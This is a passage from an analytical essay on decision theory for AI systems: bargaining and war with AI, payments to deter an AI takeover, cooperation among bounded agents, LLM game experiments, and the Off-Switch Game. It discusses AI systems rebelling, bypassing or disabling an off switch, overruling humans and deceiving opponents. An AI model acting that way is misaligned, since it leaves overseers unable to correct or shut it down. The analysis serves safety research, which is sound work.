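| | Value proportional to gains and losses | Value follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's reference point is 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.78 | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| Each side's reference point is 0.7 | 0.44 to 0.74 | None |

In this example, the sense of entitlement and the diminishing sensitivity cause a war only in combination. Entitlement makes every settlement a loss for at least one side, and diminishing sensitivity means that a much larger loss doesn't seem proportionally worse. To an agent that feels entitled to 0.7, ending up with −0.1 is only twice as bad as ending up with 0.5, though the loss is four times as large, so it would rather risk the larger loss than accept the smaller one for certain.

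This could make disputes over human control harder to settle. Suppose A represents people who now control everything, so their reference point is 1 and they count any concession as a loss. Under the square-root rule, they would demand at least 0.63. If B is an AI system that maximizes expected utility and would let them keep up to 0.7, the bargaining range is about a third as wide as it was between two maximizers.

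An agent with a fixed reference point and accurate probabilities can still satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, though its utility function has an unusual shape. It departs from expected utility theory when its reference point depends on how someone describes the options. With the square-root rule, A accepts a share of 0.6 if it considers 0.5 its due, but refuses the same share if a mediator has reminded it that it once held 0.7. No single utility function over shares fits both choices. An opponent that knew this could gain by influencing how A saw the dispute, without changing the offer.

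AI systems could pick up such habits from people. Clifton suggests that an AI system might learn human preferences without correcting for biases that make people more prone to conflict than they would like to be. It might also mistake a bias for a preference. For example, people often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and a system could interpret this as spite.

Loss aversion alone would not make a small payment enough to keep an AI system from rebelling. Suppose a system values resources in proportion to their amount, already has its payment, and would lose it if a rebellion failed. If the system weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and has a 50% chance of taking over, the payment must exceed a third of the universe's resources to deter it.

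### Games without an equilibrium

Violations of independence can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium. Suppose a convoy takes one of two roads and a raider waits on one of them. The raider takes $2 million from the convoy if they meet on the first road and $1 million if they meet on the second. If both maximize expected money, then in equilibrium each chooses the first road with probability 1/3. The raider expects 2/3 of a million dollars on either road, so it is willing to choose at random. Independence guarantees this, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as either.

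*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) showed that games of this form have no Nash equilibrium if the two prizes differ and either player strictly dislikes randomizing. Suppose the raider is the agent that squares its probabilities, which does dislike randomizing, and its utility equals its winnings in millions of dollars. It finds the two roads equally good when the convoy takes the first with probability 0.414, because each is worth about 0.34 (2 × 0.414² for the first and 1 × 0.586² for the second). But if it tosses a coin to pick a road, it has a 50% chance of winning at least $1 million, including a 21% chance of winning $2 million, which is worth only 0.50² + 0.21², or about 0.29.

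The raider would therefore rather pick one road for certain. But if the convoy knew which one, it would take the other, and the raider would then want to switch, so no pair of strategies is stable.

Crawford's solution is an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which each player may choose a definite move, but the other doesn't know which. In the example, the raider settles on one road. The convoy thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the raider chose the first road, and the raider thinks there is a 41% chance that the convoy will take the first road. Given these beliefs, neither has a better option. Crawford proves that such an equilibrium exists if the players have finitely many moves and their preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous. When independence also holds, an equilibrium in beliefs is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

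Game theory can therefore still be used without independence, but its predictions change. An analyst who assumed the raider maximized expected utility would expect the convoy to use the first road 33% of the time instead of 41%. The analyst also needs to know in which direction an agent violates independence, because a Nash equilibrium still exists if the players like randomizing. People seem to differ in whether they like it. In an experiment Crawford describes, 45% of the observations were inconsistent with independence, and of these, 59% fitted a liking for randomizing and 41% a dislike.

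Later papers extended this work. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) generalizes a result about equilibrium in beliefs from expected utility maximizers to a large class of other players. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) gives conditions under which a Nash equilibrium exists even if players care whether chance operates in one stage or several. For example, such a player might value a 25% chance of a prize differently from a gamble that pays the same prize only if two coin tosses both land heads.

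### Backing out of a lottery

Crawford assumes that players can commit to the result of a random choice. Without commitment, an agent might toss a coin and then do whatever it prefers. Clifton raises the same problem for two countries that draw lots for an indivisible holy site. The loser has no reason to give way unless something binds it to the result.

One solution is for each side to deposit a bond that it forfeits if it fights after losing the lottery. This can fail if an agent violates independence, although neither Crawford nor Clifton discusses this case. Suppose the site is worth 1 and A wins it in the lottery with probability 0.6. A would also win a war with probability 0.6, but fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1 whether it won or lost. The bond is worth 0.6. If A loses the lottery and then fights, it ends up with 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it wins the war and −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7 if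 it doesn't. If it gives way, it gets 0.

An expected utility maximizer would give way, because fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1. It would make the same choice before the lottery and after losing. Now suppose A is an optimist that takes the square root of its probabilities instead of squaring them. The table gives the value of each plan to A.

| | Give way after losing | Fight after losing |
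|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | √0.6 = 0.77 | −0.7 + √0.84 + 0.7 × √0.6 = 0.76 |
| After A has lost | 0 | −0.7 + √0.6 = 0.07 |

A enters the lottery sincerely intending to honour the result, then changes its mind when it loses. Before the draw, A already has a good chance of getting the site, so a plan to fight adds little to its weighted chances. After it loses, fighting is its only chance of getting the site, and an optimist of this kind gives that chance too much weight.

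If B foresees this, it may refuse the lottery, and the two may fight over the site even though both would prefer a binding draw. A bond above about 0.67 would hold A to the agreement. But B would have to know how A weighs probabilities after a loss, which B couldn't learn from A's honest statement of its plans.

### Unknown odds

Some agents, like the people who bet on Ellsberg's urn, dislike bets whose probabilities they don't know. If neither A nor B knows the odds of a war, this aversion makes both less willing to attack and more willing to settle. In the earlier example with vague odds, fighting was worth 0.35 to A and 0.15 to B if each judged the war by its own worst case. Both would then accept any settlement that gives A between 0.35 and 0.85, a range 0.5 wide instead of 0.2.

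However, the odds that a settlement will hold may be vaguer than the odds of winning a war. Suppose A knows that it would win a war with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.5. B offers A a share of 0.6, but the chance that B will keep its word is somewhere between 0.7 and 1. If B breaks its word, A ends up with 0.1. If A maximizes expected utility and puts the chance at 0.85, it values the offer at 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.525 and accepts. If A judges the offer by its worst case, it values the offer at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 and attacks. To prevent that attack, B would have to offer at least about 0.67.

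Agents that are averse to unknown probabilities tend to favour whichever option has better-known odds. A first war between people and AI systems would have very uncertain odds, which is a reason to expect these agents to show restraint, but a first treaty would have uncertain odds too.

Agents that aren't coherent maximizers may make this uncertainty worse for their opponents. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games* argues that a single probability distribution cannot adequately represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent who might not be rational. *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* defines an equilibrium for players who dislike such uncertainty. This equilibrium generalizes both Nash equilibrium and preparing for the worst.

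This aversion could also affect whether payments prevent a rebellion. Suppose a system with Forethought's utility function knows that it has a 50% chance of taking over, but thinks the chance that its developers will pay is anywhere from 40% to 90%. If it judges their offer by the worst case, it will reject any sum, whereas an expected utility maximizer that put the chance at 65% would accept about $147. If its chance of taking over is also uncertain, anywhere from 20% to 80%, the cautious system would accept about $70. Developers who wanted to make deals with such a system would therefore have to establish a reliable record of paying, while giving it as little information as possible about its chances of winning.

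## Coordination between agents with limited reasoning

An agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory can still choose the wrong move or be unable to follow a complicated plan. These limits can hurt a group of agents, because each has to allow for the others' mistakes as well as its own. They can also help, because an agent that cannot carry out a plan to cheat its partner has less reason to stop cooperating.

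### Mistakes in a game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two agents head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. The game resembles the earlier case of two sides that insist on incompatible demands. The payoffs here are invented.

| | Second agent swerves | Second agent dares |
|---|---|---|
| First agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First agent dares | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

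In one equilibrium the first agent always dares and the second always swerves, and in another they do the reverse. If the agents have no information about who should give way, we expect them to behave alike. Suppose each dares with probability q. Daring is then worth (1 − q) − 10q, and swerving is worth −q. The two are equal when q is 0.1, so exact maximizers dare 10% of the time and crash 1% of the time. Each loses 0.1 on average.

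In 1995, McKelvey and the economist Thomas Palfrey proposed a way to allow for mistakes, called quantal response equilibrium. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes it as a version of Nash equilibrium in which random errors affect how much utility each agent assigns to each action. The logit version makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ × its expected utility), as in the earlier model of unreliable choice, with the precision λ in place of β. The equilibrium adds a requirement that, as *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) puts it, each player correctly takes the others' mistakes into account. In Chicken, if both agents behave alike, this means that:

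q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 10q)))

With λ = 1, the solution is a daring probability of about 0.224. At that probability, daring is worth 1.24 less than swerving, and an agent with this precision picks an option that much worse about 22.4% of the time. The agents crash in 5% of their meetings instead of 1%.

| Precision λ | Chance that each agent dares | Chance of a crash | Average loss to each |
|---|---|---|---|
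| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Exact maximizers | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |

A convention about who gives way would help the agents more than better reasoning would. At λ = 1 the game has two other equilibria. In each, one agent dares 73% of the time and the other hardly ever does. If a convention settles which of these they play, the agents crash in 0.14% of meetings, less often than exact maximizers without a convention.

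If only one agent makes mistakes, it may benefit from them. A maximizer facing an agent that dares 22% of the time loses an average of 0.22 if it always swerves and 1.47 if it always dares, so it swerves. The error-prone agent then wins whenever it dares.

According to *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010), quantal response equilibrium usually predicts people's behaviour in laboratory games far better than Nash equilibrium does. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) states that such an equilibrium exists for any precision λ in any game with a finite list of moves. A precision from one game can't be used in another without checking the payoff units, because multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. The λ of 1.05 that best fitted one set of experiments with people therefore depends on the units used there.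 The logit formula is only one possible model of mistakes. *S Equilibrium* (2023) shows that in a game with three moves per player, other reasonable formulas give a whole region of predictions where the logit version gives a curve.

The predictions also depend on how an analyst lists the options. If we count swerving left and swerving right as separate moves with the same payoffs, the predicted chance of a crash at λ = 1 falls from 5% to 3.3%, although the actual danger is the same.

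A more serious problem for AI systems is that the model assumes the agents' mistakes are independent. Two copies of the same language model might misjudge the same situation in the same way. If both dared in the same 22% of their meetings, they would crash in all of those meetings. Error-incoherence doesn't measure whether two agents err together, so it can't be used to estimate how likely this is.

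Larger games are difficult even for agents that never make mistakes. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Finding a good equilibrium can be harder still. Halpern (2008) reports in *Computer Science and Game Theory* that deciding whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a certain payoff is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even very capable agents may therefore have to rely on conventions and rules of thumb.

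### Cooperation between agents that cannot count

Limited reasoning can help agents cooperate when they meet repeatedly. Suppose the two agents with a common pool of computing power play their game 100 times. In each round, each gets 3 if both share and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Aaronson uses the same payoffs to explain why exact reasoners never cooperate. In round 100 neither has anything to lose by grabbing, so both grab. Since that will happen regardless of what they do in round 99, they grab then too, and so on back to the first round. Each agent ends up with 100, though it would have had 300 if both had always shared.

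This argument assumes that an agent can use any strategy, including one that treats the last round differently. Abraham Neyman dropped that assumption in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. For example, "tit for tat", which shares in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move, needs only two states.

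Suppose both agents play tit for tat and the first one looks for a better strategy. It would gain 1 unit by grabbing only in round 100. If it grabbed once in any earlier round, it would gain 1 unit but lose 3 in the next round, when its partner retaliates, and it would lose even more by grabbing for longer. So the only profitable plan is to share 99 times and then grab.

An automaton needs 100 states to share for 99 rounds and grab in round 100. Its partner shares in every round, so it can't use the partner's moves to track the round number and has to count. With fewer than 100 states, it must be in the same state in two different rounds, after which it repeats the same sequence of states. Its state in round 100 is then one it has already been in, so if it grabs in that state, it will also have grabbed earlier. Two agents limited to between 2 and 99 states can therefore cooperate throughout,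 and neither has a better strategy available.

Neyman's players still maximize utility, each using the best strategy that its machine can carry out. This resembles what Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, call bounded optimality, which means doing at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. The players behave differently because their strategies are limited, and a similar limit would matter for agents with other kinds of preferences.

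The automata can also have many more states than the game has rounds. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the result for machines whose number of states lies between the kth root and the kth power of the number of rounds. If the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 2, for example, each agent would get at least 2.5 per round. Machines with more states than rounds can count to the end, so the equilibrium has to leave them no spare capacity for counting. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that such results usually rely on a pattern of moves so complicated that following it uses up the machine's whole capacity.

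Cooperation becomes impossible again if both machines are large enough. Halpern reports a theorem by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis that two automata with at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states each will defect in all n rounds. They also showed that limiting one player can be enough for cooperation. In a long enough game, if either automaton has fewer than 2 to the power of about n/36 states, there is an equilibrium in which both get a payoff of more than 2.5 per round.

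These numbers are small for a computer. For 100 rounds, the first threshold is 2⁹⁹ states, which takes only 99 bits of memory. A language model told that it is in round 100 of 100 doesn't even have to count. Neyman's theorem is therefore poor evidence that an inability to work out when to cheat would make AI systems cooperate.

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) offers a variant that could apply more widely. Its players may use any program, but computation reduces their payoffs. If counting the rounds reduces a player's payoff by more than the 1 unit gained by defecting in the last round, two agents playing tit for tat have no reason to change strategy. Here too, cooperation is least secure when the stakes are highest, because raising the stakes a millionfold increases the gain from defecting but not the penalty for counting.

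Limiting the agents' strategies also permits cooperation without ensuring it. Two agents that always grab are still in equilibrium. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, under suitable limits, long games have equilibria close to every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each agent at least what it could guarantee itself. One such pair is 1.8 for an agent that always shares and 3.4 for a partner that grabs in two rounds out of five. The agents still have to settle on one of these equilibria, and they may disagree about which.

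### Retaliation after a mistake

Tit for tat works badly when agents make mistakes. In this example, the first agent grabs by accident in round 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Shares | Grabs by mistake | Shares | Grabs | Shares |
| Second agent | Shares | Shares | Grabs | Shares | Grabs |

Each agent is now punishing the other for the last punishment, and their average payoff has fallen from 3 to 2. A second mistake may end the feud, or it may lead both agents to grab at once. If each is equally likely to make a mistake in any round, all four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run, so the average payoff is still 2, the same as if both agents had tossed coins. Rarer mistakes delay the feud but don't raise the long-run average. If each agent errs in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds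 on average.

Forgiveness solves much of the problem. If each agent overlooks a third of the other's grabs, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Forgiving this often doesn't make the agents easy to exploit, because a partner that grabbed every time would average 2 per round, less than it would get by sharing. But an agent has a reason to forgive only if it thinks its partner may have made a mistake.

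Complicated agreements are more fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* says that the patterns that keep large automata busy would collapse under any noise. Cooperation can also fail because one agent doesn't know what the other expects. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, describe an automaton that uses half its states for a cycle of moves that both players should follow. After any departure from the cycle, it switches to the other half and punishes its partner until the partner plays a specific, randomly chosen string of moves.

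With 20 states, a newcomer that guessed at each step would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through the cycle without being punished. It might then have to search through about as many strings to escape. The time needed to learn such a strategy grows exponentially with the number of states. Mor and colleagues also identify a class of simpler automata that a partner can learn quickly, which have one plain punishment and as few changes of move as possible. An AI system trying to cooperate with strangers would therefore benefit from being easy to understand.

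Being easy to understand is a drawback when the agents' interests are directly opposed. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Neyman reports a result by Ben-Porath that an automaton with exponentially more states than its opponent can eventually predict it and win every round. A smaller advantage gives almost no benefit in the long run. The gap in memory needn't be large. An automaton with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states, so an opponent with somewhat more than 1,000 bits could be big enough to predict it.

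### Agents that read each other's code

AI systems might avoid some of these problems by inspecting each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program shares if the other program is an exact copy of itself and grabs otherwise. If both principals submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. However, the programs would stop cooperating if their text differed at all, even by a single space.

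A better program, known as FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. So long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 breaks the deadlock. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate":

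1. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Both would then cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The formal system can check steps 1 and 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
4. The FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The argument that FairBots cooperate with each other puts no limit on how long they may search for proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a version for agents that consider only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, they still cooperate, even if their code differs. An agent can predict the other without having more computing power, because a proof about what a program does can be much shorter than a run of the program.

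The agents don't need utility functions for this, but each agent's move must follow from its code, and a proof of this must be short enough to find. FairBot won't cooperate with an agent that cooperates at random 99% of the time, because no proof exists that the agent will cooperate. Critch's result therefore helps agents that are short of time but not agents that make random mistakes. No one knows how to prove what a large neural network will do in an open-ended negotiation, either. Such a network might hand the decision to a small program that others could check, but it would then need to show that it couldn't overrule the program.

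Agents that can make credible commitments may still commit to incompatible demands. Clifton suggests adding a fallback for when the first commitments clash, such as another round of bargaining. One kind of fallback is a safe Pareto improvement, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed. It changes the agents' instructions so that every principal does at least as well as under the original instructions, no matter how the agents would have played.

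In Chicken, for instance, the principals might arrange to lose 2 each in a crash instead of 10, but have their agents act as if the loss were still 10. Agents that follow these instructions will crash as often as before, so the average loss from crashes falls from 0.1 to 0.02 for exact maximizers, and from 0.5 to 0.1 for agents with a precision of 1. The principals gain without having to predict how often their agents will dare.

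The instruction to treat a crash as a loss of 10 is essential. If exact maximizers acted on the knowledge that a crash would lose them only 2, each would dare half the time. They would crash in 25% of their meetings and lose 0.5 on average, five times as much as when crashes were more dangerous. The proposal therefore relies on agents playing the same way whenever they are given the same utilities, which a language model might not do if its choices depend on the order or wording of its options.

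A principal must also want the fallback. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied agents that submit programs able to read one another. Under mild conditions on the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers a program that renegotiates bad outcomes. This guarantees each agent at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken that payoff is −1, so an agent would do no worse after a clash than if it had given way.

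If a fallback improved every outcome and affected nobody's behaviour, an agent would only have to prefer better outcomes to worse ones to adopt it. But an opponent might make bolder demands if it knew that a clash would be less harmful. To weigh that risk against the benefit, an agent needs probabilities for how others will respond and a way to compare the resulting lotteries, which the proof does with expected utility. An agent with preferential gaps might have no preference about adopting the fallback, and one that judged programs by their worst case might reject it.

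### Language models in games

Experiments can show what current language models do in such situations, but many of the results are ambiguous about whether the models are coherent, because either defection or cooperation can maximize some utility function. If a model chose differently in two games that differed only in wording, that would be evidence of incoherence.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and several other models play ten-round games. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, but after a partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner cooperated from then on. When the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes, it became willing to cooperate again. This looks like a habit, or a pessimistic belief about partners, that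 changed sensibly with new information. It would still be dangerous if two interacting agents shared it, because one slip would end their cooperation.

GPT-4 coordinated poorly in a repeated game where both players want to make the same choice but each has a different favourite. The natural solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated. It could predict the partner's next move but didn't use the prediction. It coordinated better when prompted to state a prediction before choosing. This is evidence of limited reasoning, since the payoffs and the partner's behaviour were the same in both versions. GPT-4 is an old model, and the reasoning that newer models do before answering may have the same effect without a special prompt.

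More reasoning doesn't always produce more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues tested models in a public goods game, where players can contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone or keep their money and free-ride on others' contributions. Some conventional models sustained high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often failed to. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which better reasoners more easily see the advantage of defecting. But the models also differed in their training, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference, and free-riding is also what a selfish maximizer would do.

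An earlier study of shared resources found failures that hurt everyone. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of five agents fish from a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, and the agents then empty it. Of 15 models, even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the researchers had them consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

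That prompt did not change the fish or the rules, so its effect is some evidence that the models did not choose by reasoning fully about how to maximize a fixed utility function. The result doesn't show whether the prompt changed the models' goals or led them to consider a consequence they had overlooked.

Prompts also affect bargaining. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents instructed to be warm tended to get better results overall, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. These differences are not evidence of incoherence, since the instructions told the agents how to behave, but they suggest that a principal's instructions can affect the chance of a deal as much as the bargaining range does.

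*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. Threats more often led opponents to escalate in return than to comply. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. The models also tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed.

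GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it faced a deadline than in open-ended games. A consistent maximizer might well do the same, because an agent near the end of a game has less future cooperation to lose. The models' refusal to back down is harder to interpret. They may have learned it from fiction and strategic writing, or they may have treated the crisis as a game to win, with no real deaths to avoid. The study covered only 21 games, three models and one set of rules, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI systems would escalate a real crisis. But the results are some evidence against the hope that models able to reason about an opponent's beliefs will also reach a settlement.

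## Shutdown and deference to human control

People could still switch off AI systems that refused to back down in a real crisis, provided the systems let them. The usual reason to doubt that they would is that a system can hardly achieve its goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Some researchers would solve this with an expected utility maximizer that is unsure what people want, and so has a reason to let them decide whether to shut it down. Others would instead build an agent that is not an expected utility maximizer and has no preference about when it shuts down.

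### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an uncertain maximizer. A robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for a human, who either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but is uncertain how much she would value the action. She knows, but can't write down all her preferences in advance.

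Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes mistakes, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot defers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who makes no mistakes, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It gains because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting would be worth less than acting at once, assuming the robot expected the action to be good on balance.

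Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The expected value of deferring is at least 2, the expected value of acting, only while the human's error rate e is at most 0.4, so the robot stops deferring to a human who is wrong more often than that. The robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks acting is more likely to be right than wrong, it defers only to a human who errs no more often than it would. For example, a robot that is 99% sure of its plan would overrule someone who errs 2% of the time.

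In the original model, the human errs less often when more is at stake, and the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is then:

σ² × (average sensitivity of her decision) − |μ| × (chance that she overrides the robot's best guess)

The human's sensitivity is how fast the chance that she allows the action rises with the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. Deferring is therefore better for the robot when it is uncertain and the human is competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

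Developers could make the robot defer more by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but it would then be worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what she wanted, and then decide for itself.

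### Which steps need expected utility

The case for deferring to a faultless human relies on almost none of expected utility theory. Deferring yields 10 if the action is good, the same as acting, and 0 if it is bad, the same as switching off. The agent therefore only has to prefer an option that is better than each alternative in one case and no worse in the other. It could violate independence, or have no idea of the probabilities, and still defer.

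Once the human can make mistakes, deferring is no longer always best, and the agent has to weigh the opportunity it might miss by deferring against the disaster the human might prevent. The table applies the same payoffs to four kinds of agent from earlier sections. The original paper does not include these calculations.

| Agent | Highest human error rate at which it defers | What it does above that rate |
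|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximizer | 40% | Acts |
| Optimist that takes the square root of its probabilities | 35% | Acts |
| Agent that judges by the worst case, and puts the chance that the action is good between 0.3 and 0.9 | 30% | Switches itself off |
| Cautious agent that squares its probabilities | 26% | Switches itself off |

The two pessimistic agents stop deferring sooner than the maximizer, but they do so by switching themselves off, which is safe here only because switching off is harmless. An autopilot that shut down mid-flight whenever it doubted the pilot could be dangerous.

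An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between acting and deferring. For example, it might allow any probability from 0.3 to 0.9 that its action is good, and prefer an option only if that option is better at all of them. It would then prefer deferring if the human errs less than 10% of the time, and acting if the human errs more than 70% of the time. Between those rates it would have no preference (a preferential gap). Under Bewley's rule of inertia, it would stick with its default, whether that was deferring or acting. Developers could set the default, but so could anyone else who controlled the agent's starting instructions.

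### Agents that would rather not ask

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an AI might not defer even if it wants what people want and is unsure what that is. One is that it might not value learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation before a decision, but his proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth lists three kinds of agent for which free information can be unwelcome:

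- agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes and so violate independence;
- agents that have a range of probabilities instead of a single one;
- agents that think they might update their beliefs incorrectly.

The cautious agent in the table belongs to the first kind. Suppose it thinks the action is good with probability 0.8, and the human errs 30% of the time. The agent values acting at once at −10 + 20 × 0.8² = 2.8. If it asks the human and she says no, the probability that the action is good falls to 63%, which is too low for this agent, so it will switch itself off. Before asking, the agent values this plan at only −10 + 10 × 0.94² + 10 × 0.56² = 1.97, because the plan forgoes too many good actions, so it prefers to act without asking.

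A maximizer wouldn't defer in this case either, since it values acting at 6 and deferring at 5. But it would be willing to hear her answer, because it would act whatever she said. The cautious agent avoids her answer because it would obey a refusal. People might therefore control the cautious agent by making sure their objections reach it before it acts, but this wouldn't work on the maximizer.

The third kind of agent may be the most realistic. Updating beliefs exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated AI would know that its updating could go wrong. Neth points out that even a tiny chance of this creates some situation in which a maximizer should refuse free information. The result doesn't establish how common those situations are.

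### Misleading answers

Neth's other reason applies even to a perfect expected utility maximizer. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks her utility from the booking could be anything from −10 to 90, with equal probability, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, it is worth:

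0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If the error rate ε is above about 1.2%, Rob therefore books without asking. Alice might mumble, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants, so an error rate that high is plausible.

Good's theorem still holds in this example, so Rob wouldn't mind hearing Alice's answer if it could ignore it. Deferring is different because it obliges Rob to do what she says. At an error rate of 2%, listening is worth 40 and deferring slightly less.

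One reply is that Rob is right not to defer when Alice is more likely than Rob to be mistaken. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs about her preferences are reasonable. But the appeal of the Off-Switch Game was that developers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about them may be just as hard. A wrongly confident AI could make a permanent change to the environment without asking. This is a serious objection to calling such a system provably safe, but a weaker one to using uncertainty as one safeguard among several, since an uncertain AI would still defer in many cases where a confident one would not.

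### When the AI and the human know different things

A human who makes no mistakes may still lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI helping a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system a piece of code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and both players want the highest payoff. Not running the code has a payoff of 0.

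| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the human can't tell which code it has. She refuses if she has the old system, where running the code averages −1, and agrees if she has the new one, where it averages 2, so the expected payoff is 1. The best policy for both of them is for the AI to run old-system code without asking and ask only about new-system code, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

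The AI could always defer without loss if it could tell the human which code it had. She would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues show that the AI can defer less when the human knows somewhat more or the AI can tell her somewhat more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, the best policy has the AI run one type of code without asking. Letting the AI send one more kind of message can also make it go from always asking to hardly ever asking.

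These examples involve no errors, hidden goals or unusual preferences. An AI that knows far more than it can explain would have the same reason to bypass people, and changing its attitude to risk would not give them the information they lack.

### When the human cannot compare the options

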